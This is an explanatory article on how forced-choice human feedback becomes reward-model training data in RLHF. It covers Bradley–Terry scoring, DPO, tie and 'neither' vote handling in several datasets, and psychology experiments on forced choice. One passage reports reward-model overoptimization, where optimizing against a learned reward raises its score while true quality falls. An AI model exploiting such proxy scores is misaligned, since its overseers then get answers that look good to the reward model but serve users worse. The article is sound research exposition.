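# Forced choice in human feedback: what happens to reward models when annotators must pick an answer

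## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. In the most common version, a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then use the scores to train the language model or to select among its answers. The task is a forced choice if the annotator must pick one of the answers shown.

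Developers ask people to compare answers rather than score them because comparing is easier. In an example from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still know which of two answers is more accurate. The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's feedback was enough for most of the tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI produced by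 applying the method to general requests.

### From a pick to a score

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical comparison. The prompt to the language model is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer is that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague statement about light interacting with the atmosphere. The annotator picks the first, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer become a row in the dataset.

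Annotators often do more than pick one of two answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Other teams collect graded votes, such as "much better" or "slightly better". According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course, almost everyone trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, whatever form the feedback takes.

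The reward model usually starts life as a language model. Engineers take off the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. At first that number means nothing. To give it a meaning they need a rule that connects scores with picks, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

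P(A picked over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose the answer about scattering has a score of 2 and the vague one has a score of 1. The chance that an annotator picks the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. A gap of two points would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and the scale has no fixed zero.

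Training runs the formula in the other direction: the picks are known, and the scores have to fit them. For each row the engineers compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the current scores predicted the pick:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer).

With scores of 2 and 1 and a pick for the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the annotator picked the vague answer, it would be −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Each row pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the opposite pick, which is 0.27 if the annotator picks the first answer and 0.73 if she picks the vague one. An arbitrary pick therefore moves the scores more when it contradicts them than when it agrees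 with them.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions under which people's picks would follow this formula. It assumes that each answer has a fixed value, and that each annotator sees that value with a personal bias and picks the answer that then looks better. It also assumes that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the 27% who would pick the vague answer are people whose bias outweighs a real difference in value. The assumptions don't cover annotators who see no difference between the answers or who would reject both.

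Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models with the same formula used 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer. The reward model can still score answers that nobody has compared, because it scores each answer from features of its text and can apply what it learned from one pair to others. A bad label can therefore also affect the scores of answers outside its own pair.

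### From a score to a changed language model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: a program tries things, and whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely next time. In RLHF the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, in the work on summaries and on InstructGPT) shifts the language model's parameters towards answers that score well. No annotator reads these answers. To keep the process in check, developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

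reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new is the answer's probability under the model being trained, p_old is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. When β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw during its own training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with this procedure to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

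Best-of-N doesn't change the language model. For each prompt, the system generates N answers, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no reward model can do better at best-of-N than one that ranks every answer correctly. But the choice is again only a comparison among the available answers, so if all N are poor, the user still gets a poor answer.

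Both uses select for the reward model's mistakes as well as for good answers, because an overrated answer can also get the top score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its picks and optimized against those. The gold score first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with up to 300,000 comparisons and asked how much improvement a given amount of data can support. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and a budget for how far the tuned model may drift from the original. When the number of comparisons is the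 limit, going from a thousand to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. In both experiments the stand-in annotator was a scoring model, which gives every answer a number and so almost always ranks one above the other. This matters for forced choice because human annotators sometimes have no preference between two answers.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works from the same rows of chosen and rejected answers but trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized reward above. For any given set of scores, algebra yields the language model that would do best on it: take the starting probability of each answer, multiply by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses an answer's score through its probabilities, as β ×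 log(p_new / p_old) plus a term that is equal for all answers to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β × log(p_new / p_old) for the chosen answer − β × log(p_new / p_old) for the rejected answer).

Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger adjustment when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. This makes training much simpler, but it adds no information to the recorded comparison, and a poorly founded choice now affects the language model directly rather than through a reward model.

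### What the pick leaves out

Now suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer says Sydney while the other says Melbourne. The annotator knows the capital is Canberra, but she has to pick one of the two. She might pick Melbourne because the federal parliament sat there until 1927, or Sydney because that answer reads better or appears on the left. An annotator who doesn't know the capital may go by tone, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for confident wrong answers among the hazards of preference data. In each case the dataset gains a row of the same form as the one about the blue sky, and the reward model is trained to score one wrong answer above the other.

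Such a row can still be useful. Lambert observes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the "less incorrect" one, and that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong, provided the labels are good. For example, a proof with one mistake is closer to a correct proof than a page of nonsense is. But someone who has only the row can't tell whether the annotator made a considered judgement of that kind or picked an answer arbitrarily.

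The same prompt can produce at least four situations, and in each of them the annotator ends up pressing a button:

| Situation | Answer she picks | Answer she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A real preference | "Canberra." | "Sydney." |
| Two equally good answers | "Canberra." | "It is Canberra." |
| Two unacceptable answers | "Sydney." | "Melbourne." |
| Merits that conflict | "Canberra." | A full and useful history of how Canberra became the capital, with one wrong date |

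All four rows of the table have the same label, with the left answer chosen and the right answer rejected. The label does not record which situation held. In the last three, the annotator may well have felt indecision, which here means not wanting to pick either answer, for whatever reason. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) makes the related point that processing the data into "chosen" and "rejected" ignores how good the answers were on average.

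Standard practice is to treat every row of comparison data as a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit measurement model, which assumes that each person has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. They accept that this is reasonable for many comparisons, especially when one answer is plainly better. The assumption is weaker when the answers are nearly identical, which is common. Lambert's textbook includes an example of two answers with very similar content that ChatGPT asked him to choose between.

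Whether two answers are both unacceptable depends on the question as well as on the answers. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) describe an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before a person would accept it. They argue that this threshold is much higher for factual questions than for creative ones, where small errors do little harm. A person may accept a slightly clumsy poem, but not "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. If an annotator picks "Sydney" over "Melbourne", the choice doesn't record that "Sydney" was unacceptable.

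An annotator may also think highly of both answers but have no single scale on which to compare them. The InstructGPT project faced this problem with requests for potentially harmful material, where being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore give the same two answers opposite labels without changing her opinion of either. If different qualities decide different comparisons, people may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of three scores, one per answer, can reproduce this cycle, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) counts among the violations of the Bradley–Terry model.

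More annotators per pair would only partly help. If a hundred people compared "Canberra." with "It is Canberra.", they would probably split about evenly, and the formula would rightly assign equal scores. But people could split the same way on a pair where they thought both answers useless, or where they were torn between accuracy and completeness. If both answers were wrong and most people found Sydney the more forgivable mistake, the result would look like a real preference for a good answer. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and we cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the other 27% came from carelessness, how much from near-equal answers and how much from pairs where nobody wanted either answer.

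## Which options do annotators get, and what happens to votes for neither?

Projects differ in the options they give annotators who want neither answer. Some offer a button for ties, some a button for rejecting both answers, and some only a scale of preference strengths. Developers then either use the votes that name no winner in some form or discard them before training.

### The designs of 2017 and 2022

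The contractors who compared robot clips for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 could decline to pick a clip. They pressed the left or right arrow key to pick one, the up key for "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and the down key for "can't tell" if they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. For the Atari games, the researchers asked people to use "can't tell" as little as possible.

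The database excluded comparisons marked "can't tell" and stored each tie as a label split evenly between the two clips. The loss for a tie was the average of the losses for the two possible picks. If the clips have scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 for picking the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 for picking the other, so the loss for a tie is 0.81. That loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together.

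Contractors had no key for rejecting both clips, although in one task they often saw two failures. A simulated robot had to keep a pendulum upright, and the researchers told contractors to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen". Two fallen pendulums therefore got the same label as two upright ones. This probably did little harm, because the reward model also learned from comparisons between fallen and upright pendulums, which would lower the reward it predicted for fallen ones. Christiano and colleagues say of experiments with a simulated annotator that ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

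Anthropic used a different design to collect its helpfulness and harmlessness data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The chosen response became the next turn of the conversation, so workers had to pick one to continue. Late in the project, some workers could also edit a response, so a worker who liked neither could supply a better one. The researchers recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. Edits affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

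Workers had to favour A or B, but the buttons formed a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. In the instructions for the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose a button towards the middle if the responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems. They explained that this would help them avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. It helped because they later deleted every comparison with the weakest available preference. They gave all the others equal weight.

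The middle of the scale therefore served as an unlabeled "neither" option. It also covered ties and slight preferences, so even the raw clicks could not show how often workers thought both responses were bad. If a worker thought both were bad but forgot the instruction, or clicked one step further from the middle, the comparison became an ordinary row of training data.

### A button for the worst cases

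*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset whose annotators could reject both answers. Three to five people judged each pair, choosing among seven options. Six options rated one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and were stored as numbers from −3 to 3, excluding zero. The seventh, "Neither response is valid", was stored as −100. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers.

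Annotators who thought two responses were equal had to prefer the shorter one or, if the lengths were the same, use their own judgement. The researchers averaged the three most similar votes on each pair, rounded the result to a whole number, and left out pairs that came to zero. If annotators break a tie in different directions, say with votes of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. If all three follow the rule and choose the shorter response, the pair stays in the data as a slight preference for that response. More ties therefore end up as preferences when annotators follow the guidelines more carefully. Some annotators still called the two responses equal when asked to justify their votes in writing.

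The guidelines tell annotators to choose the neither option if neither response follows the instructions or provides a correct answer. That sounds broad, but the next sentence restricts it: "This is meant to be used only for egregious issues." Annotators should state a preference if both responses could be improved but contain no critical error. They should also state one if the better response is misleading and the worse one is wrong, though some people might reasonably call that case "neither".

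In the worked example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. Both are wrong, so the correct vote is neither, because the time in Singapore is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

Wang and colleagues excluded neither votes but kept the other votes on the same pair. Suppose that two of five annotators reject both responses and the other three vote 1, 2 and 2. The average of those three votes is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair enters the training data as "Response 2 is better". The label doesn't record that two of the five annotators rejected both responses. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs. Skipped tasks and neither votes left fewer than three usable judgements in fewer than 10% of samples, but this doesn't show how common neither votes were, since a pair with five annotators could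 lose two votes and still have three.

The same group later changed the rule for the larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators chose among the same seven options, but a single vote for neither now removed the whole pair. More precise guidelines allowed annotators to vote for neither only if they had rated both responses 1 or 2 on a five-point helpfulness scale. The option was for responses "so bad that there is no point in identifying a winner".

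These guidelines also include a pair in which both responses are flawed but a preference is still reasonable. The question is who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response because it gets the main point right, even though it contains more mistakes.

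The stricter deletion rule avoids labels that hide a minority of rejections, but it makes whether a pair is kept depend on how many people judge it. If each annotator independently has a one-in-five chance of rejecting a certain pair, the pair is kept about half the time with three annotators (0.8³ = 51%) and about a third of the time with five (0.8⁵ = 33%). The rule is most likely to delete pairs in which both responses are poor, so it leaves less data on the prompts that the models handled worst. The released dataset has 40,476 pairs, including those with an average of zero, which Wang and colleagues left out when they trained reward models.

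Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could also refuse a task by flagging it, for example because it needed coding skills they were not supposed to use, asked for medical or legal advice, or required internet access that the models lacked. An annotator who couldn't judge a pair could therefore flag the request instead of voting neither, which would have meant calling both responses bad.

### Four buttons on Chatbot Arena

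Paid annotators work under guidelines like these, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, get much less instruction. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that A is better, that B is better, that it is a tie, or that both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a visitor who cannot choose may continue the conversation until there is a winner, and that the last two options are for visitors who are unsure, although a visitor can also be sure that both answers are bad.

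The site added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, within days of the first recorded votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed the 1,795,852 blind votes from May 2023 to 14 August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Of these, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", a share that varied from month to month. More than a third of the votes, roughly 640,000, had no winner.

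That is the best available indication of how often people decline to pick when they can, but it doesn't apply directly to paid annotation. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and many of the 2023 models were weak. Visitors can also reject both answers for any reason, whereas the Nvidia guidelines reserve that option for egregious cases. If Arena had offered only two buttons, some of these visitors would have left without voting and others would have picked an answer anyway, but there is no way to tell from the log how many would have done each.

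Analysts who rank models from Arena votes must decide how to handle this third. Chiang and colleagues describe their ranking method for votes with a winner and note that it extends to ties. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used a newer release of the data. They counted a tie as half a win for each model, equivalent to the evenly split label of 2017, and excluded the "both are bad" votes. This left 89,193 votes for a winner and 19,375 ties.

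An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose voters compare two models 100 times. They prefer model A 40 times and model B 20 times, call a tie 20 times, and find both answers bad 20 times.

| Treatment | A's share of the wins | Gap in Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both are bad" votes | 40 of 60 (67%) | 0.69 |
| Count ties as half a win each, drop "both are bad" votes | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 0.51 |
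| Count both kinds of vote as half a win each | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.41 |

Model A leads under all three treatments, but by different margins. The difference may hardly matter for a ranking of many models, since Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between their main ratings and ratings that drop all ties. But their ratings use thousands of votes per model, whereas a reward model often has one vote per pair, so deleting a vote usually deletes the pair. None of the three treatments would show that a fifth of the voters wanted neither answer, and the middle one would give the same result however many people pressed "both are bad".

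### When the data makers declare the tie

Researchers can also discard pairs without a winner when no human annotator is involved. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer each of 100 criminal law questions six times, with a different set of retrieved passages each time. This gave 600 groups of four answers and 3,600 possible comparisons. Another language model labelled every answer separately, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. The researchers discarded ties and kept 1,220 pairs, about a third.

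In half of the 600 cases, the passages did not contain the evidence needed for an answer. The rule then counted declining to answer as right and any attempt to answer as wrong. If one model declined and the other tried, the one that declined won. If both declined or both made up an answer, the pair was a tie. Franzone and colleagues thus treated two good answers and two bad ones alike, although they had separate labels that distinguished them. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs still learns that declining is better than inventing an answer, since declining wins in every mixed pair. But it loses the direct information that in some cases all the available answers were unacceptable.

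### Never asking, deleting and using

The projects compare as follows.

| Project | How a judge can avoid naming a winner | What happens to the vote or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and game clips, 2017 | "Tie" | Counts as half a pick for each clip |
| | "Can't tell" | Never enters the database |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2022 | Weakest preference on the scale | The comparison drops out |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | "Neither response is valid" | The vote drops out, the other votes stay |
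| HelpSteer3-Preference | "Neither response is valid" | One such vote removes the pair |
| Chatbot Arena, as used by Moondra and colleagues | "Tie" | Counts as half a win for each model |
| | "Both are bad" | The vote drops out |
| Legal answers, 2026 | Equal labels for both answers | The pair drops out |

Developers can give annotators no way to say that both answers are bad, let them say so and delete those votes, or let them say so and use the votes. Developers have the same three choices for ties, but they don't always treat ties and neither votes the same way. Christiano and colleagues used ties but never asked whether both clips were bad, while the Nvidia researchers never asked about ties and deleted the neither votes.

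If annotators can't vote for neither, anyone who wants to find the arbitrary picks later has to infer them from other signs. Deleting votes for neither helps by keeping many of these picks out of the data, but it leaves the reward model with fewer examples of bad answers, which it will still have to score during training and in best-of-N sampling. Deletion also removes the evidence of how often the models failed, unless the developers publish the raw votes. Chatbot Arena published its raw votes, so Chen and colleagues could interpret "both are bad" to mean that neither answer had reached the voter's acceptance threshold.

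None of the projects in the table trains a reward model on "neither" votes. One obstacle is that the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. It can treat a tie as a difference of zero, but it can't represent a "neither" vote, which means that both scores are low.

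## Does having to choose change what people choose?

Researchers in moral psychology, marketing and economics have studied forced choice by giving the same options to two groups, one that has to choose and one that may decline. Forcing undecided people to choose adds noise if they guess, but if they tend to resolve their doubts in the same direction, it adds a bias that more votes won't remove.

### Kidneys and coin flips

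In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues ran such a comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on each patient's age, number of dependent children and number of drinks per day before the diagnosis. They also read that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year.

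Everyone answered the same 15 questions in the same order. The free group, of 62 people, could pick a patient or "flip a coin", while the forced group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. (The paper's appendix gives 60 and 59, but the vote counts fit 62 and 60.) For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient and the other the minority patient. The free group cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for minority patients and 275 for the coin, so 30% of its answers were indecisive. The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients.

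Analysts usually either drop indecisive votes or count each as half a vote for each side. If either treatment were right, applying it to the group that was free not to choose should give about the same result as forcing people to choose.

| Group and treatment | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free group, coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Free group, coin flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |
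| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |

The forced result lies between the other two. Dropping the coin flips assumes that undecided people would have voted like everyone else, with almost nine in ten picking the majority patient, while splitting them assumes an even divide. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the totals also allow a rough estimate of how undecided people vote when they have to choose. Scaled up from 60 people to 62, the forced group cast about 776 majority votes and 154 minority votes, which is 195 and 80 more than the free group. Those 275 extra votes correspond to the free group's 275 coin flips, so undecided people seem to pick the majority patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose.

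On these figures, about half of the people who would otherwise have picked the minority patient chose the coin, but only a quarter of those who would have picked the majority patient did. The odds in favour of the majority patient were therefore 7.9 to 1 with the coin and 5.0 to 1 without it. This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. But the odds can shift without anyone changing their mind about the patients, if people who lean towards the minority patient lean less firmly and so use the coin more often.

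The pattern also varied between questions. On the tenth, 35 of the 62 people in the free group flipped the coin, 22 chose the majority patient and five chose the other. If those 35 had split evenly, 64% of the group would have chosen the majority patient. In the forced group, 54 of 60 people (90%) did. On the first question, the free group chose the majority patient by 31 to 5, with 26 coin flips, while the forced group divided 38 to 22, so the undecided people, if anything, favoured the minority patient. Figures for single questions are imprecise with so few people, but guessing is a poor explanation for the result on the tenth.

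McElfresh and colleagues give an example that may show what is happening. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly save the one who drinks less, but most people flip a coin if that's an option. The forced picks are based on a real difference between the patients, so they aren't guesses. But most people apparently don't think that one drink a week should decide who lives.

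The same patient led on all 15 questions whether or not people had to choose, and only the margins differed. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know which patient more people favor, but under the Bradley–Terry model the margin determines the gap between two scores.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. McElfresh and colleagues applied Pearson's chi-squared test to the pooled votes and rejected both treatments of indecision, dropping the coin flips and splitting them, with p-values below 0.01. The test treats every vote as independent, but each participant answered 15 questions, and the researchers mention no correction for this. Recalculated from the totals, the test statistic is 8.5 for dropping the coin flips and 11.1 for splitting them, and the 5% significance threshold is 3.8. Under the standard correction for repeated answers, a correlation between one person's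 votes of about 0.10 would bring the first statistic down to the threshold, and one of about 0.13 would bring down the second. Correlations of that size are quite plausible. However, with the coin flips dropped, the majority share was higher in the free group on 13 of the 15 questions (by less than a percentage point on three of them), so a few unusual questions don't explain the result.

A coin flip lets participants decline to choose, but it also gives both patients an equal chance. Some participants may have picked it because they couldn't decide, and others because they thought a lottery was fair. The same group fitted mathematical models of indecision to a larger survey and found that no single explanation accounted for everyone's answers.

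### Treating lives equally

A dispute about self-driving cars involved a similar missing option. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, showed visitors situations in which a self-driving car would kill one of two groups of people, and asked them which group it should spare. It collected 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants showed strong preferences for saving more lives and younger people, and weaker ones, such as for saving women.

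In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this forced-choice format made people appear to want unequal treatment. A visitor who thought sex should make no difference still had to send the car towards the man or the woman. In several studies, Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both kinds of people equally, and people overwhelmingly chose it.

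A weak preference could arise in the forced version even if most visitors had none. Suppose that 80 of 100 visitors think sex is irrelevant and pick at random, 15 want to save women, and five want to save men. On average the women get 55 votes and the men 45. The result would be the same if all 100 visitors had firm views and 55 favoured women. So the forced votes don't show whether most of the public wants equal treatment or the public is almost evenly divided between saving women and saving men.

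The Moral Machine's researchers replied that their site had offered nearly the same choice. Visitors who agreed to further questions could set nine sliders, one for each characteristic. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating the two equally.

A slider and a set of buttons may still give different results. Someone who leans slightly towards saving the baby can move the slider a little, but with three buttons she must choose between equality and a plain preference for the young, and may well choose equality. An explicit equality button also makes it easier to see which answer looks fair, and some people may press it for that reason.

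The two formats answer different questions, so neither is simply the correct one. "Treat them equally" is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't settle what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting somebody. The forced question does produce an answer for that case, but the answer may only be a tie-breaker, and many of the people who gave it might object to seeing it written into a rule.

### Shoppers who may leave without buying

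Marketing researchers have a practical reason to study refusals, since customers who like nothing usually leave. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, found that when people have to buy something, compromise options, which lie between two extremes, and options that are average in every respect benefit more than other products.

Suppose a shop sells a cheap, slow laptop, an expensive, fast one, and one in between. A customer who can't decide whether speed is worth the money may go home without a laptop. If an experimenter makes her choose, she may take the middle one because it is the easiest to justify. A survey that doesn't let people decline would then overestimate demand for the middle laptop. Dropping the refusals from a survey that allows them wouldn't give the same result as forcing everyone to choose, because the people who refuse would have chosen differently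 from the rest.

It is unclear how widely effects of this kind apply. In the related attraction effect, adding a clearly inferior product increases demand for the better product it resembles. Consumer researchers had documented dozens of cases in which an "irrelevant" third option changed preferences between two others, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect may be largely limited to products described purely by numbers. In their studies, it typically didn't occur when people experienced the products or could perceive one of the qualities directly. They didn't test forced choice, but their results are a reason for caution in generalising from any one finding on choice sets.

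People may decline to choose because they find nothing attractive, expect something better elsewhere, or want to avoid a difficult trade-off. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) argued that people also hesitate when no option is clearly ahead of the others. He asked 190 students to imagine buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some saw one attractive product in each category. Others also saw a second product, which was either about equally attractive or clearly worse. Everyone could put off the decision to gather more information or look for alternatives.

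The share of students who put off the decision rose by 12 percent when Dhar added an equally attractive product. Whether the two products differed in two features or four made no significant difference, so the number of trade-offs didn't seem to matter. In another of his seven studies, the effect was weaker when people first practised weighing the products' features in terms of money. Dhar also distinguishes indifferent buyers, who don't care which product they get, from undecided ones, who aren't yet ready to commit.

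This account is hard to rely on because a later series of 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, cast doubt on the link between difficult choices and putting off a decision. The doubt extends to the finding that people defer more when they see two options rather than one.

An option to decline may affect even the answers of people who never use it. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that its mere presence can change how consumers choose. One plausible reason is that people who must pick only have to compare the products with each other, while people who may decline also have to judge whether any of them is good enough. If so, analysts can't recover forced choices from free ones, or the reverse, just by reassigning the votes of those who declined.

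### Are forced choices less consistent?

If people have to choose when they have no clear preference, they may contradict themselves later. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of St Andrews (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022). Participants saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from the same set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

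One participant in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had put off the choice on that menu made it at the end and paid £1 in one experiment or 50p in the other. Changing an earlier pick cost £4 or £6, so waiting was cheaper than choosing carelessly and switching. About a third of the free group put off a choice at least once. On average, free participants put off the choice on about one menu in six.

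The researchers counted a participant as consistent if a single ranking of the five headsets could explain all her picks. A participant who took headset A from a menu that included B, and later took B from a menu that included A, would be inconsistent. Of those who had to choose, 73 of 128 (57%) were consistent, compared with 109 of 154 (71%) of those who could decline. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018), but not in either one alone.

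Part of this gap arises because participants who decline have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore calculated how often random picks from the same menus would be consistent. The chance was practically zero for people who chose from all 26 menus, but averaged about 10% for the menus on which free participants made a choice. Subtracting these chance rates from the observed rates leaves 57.0% for the forced group and 60.9% for the free group. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about four, and the researchers report no significance test for the remaining difference.

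Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the third who described themselves as most indecisive, 47% were consistent if they had to choose and 78% if they could decline. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. The raw gap therefore came mainly from indecisive people, but they also declined more often, which again gave them fewer chances to be inconsistent.

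Practice seemed to help those who had to choose. Their odds of making an inconsistent pick fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the free group did not clearly improve. When the researchers left out everyone's first five decisions, the raw gap between the groups fell from 14 points to 8. Being forced to choose may have led some participants to work out what they wanted.

A third experiment is closer to most preference data because it used only pairs. Participants chose between six lotteries, two at a time (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”*). All six had an expected value of €20 but differed in prizes and risk. People counted as inconsistent if their preferences ran in a cycle. Of the 100 people who had to choose, 21% avoided all cycles, compared with 27% of the 150 who could decline, and the difference wasn't significant (p =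 0.37).

Among participants who were free to decline and did so at least once, 38% avoided cycles, significantly more than in the forced group. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn against treating this difference as an effect of free choice, because these participants had selected themselves by declining. The high rate of cycles in both groups may be more striking. When two options have the same average payoff and differ in several respects, most people contradict themselves at least once in 15 comparisons, whether or not they can decline.

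Together, the three experiments only weakly support the idea that forced choice makes people less consistent. Consistent choices also don't always express a preference. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient who drinks less is consistent, even if she would rather flip a coin every time.

### From kidneys and headsets to chatbot answers

In both the experiments and chatbot annotation, many people decline to choose when they can. In the kidney study, 30% of answers were coin flips, and on Chatbot Arena more than a third of votes had no winner. The headset figure was lower, about one in six, perhaps because declining cost money. These ways of declining don't all mean the same thing. A tie, a coin flip and a delay can all express indecision, but only Arena had a button for saying that both responses were bad. Gerasimou (2021) found experimental evidence that indifference and an inability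 to compare are distinct, which is a reason not to merge all these votes into one category.

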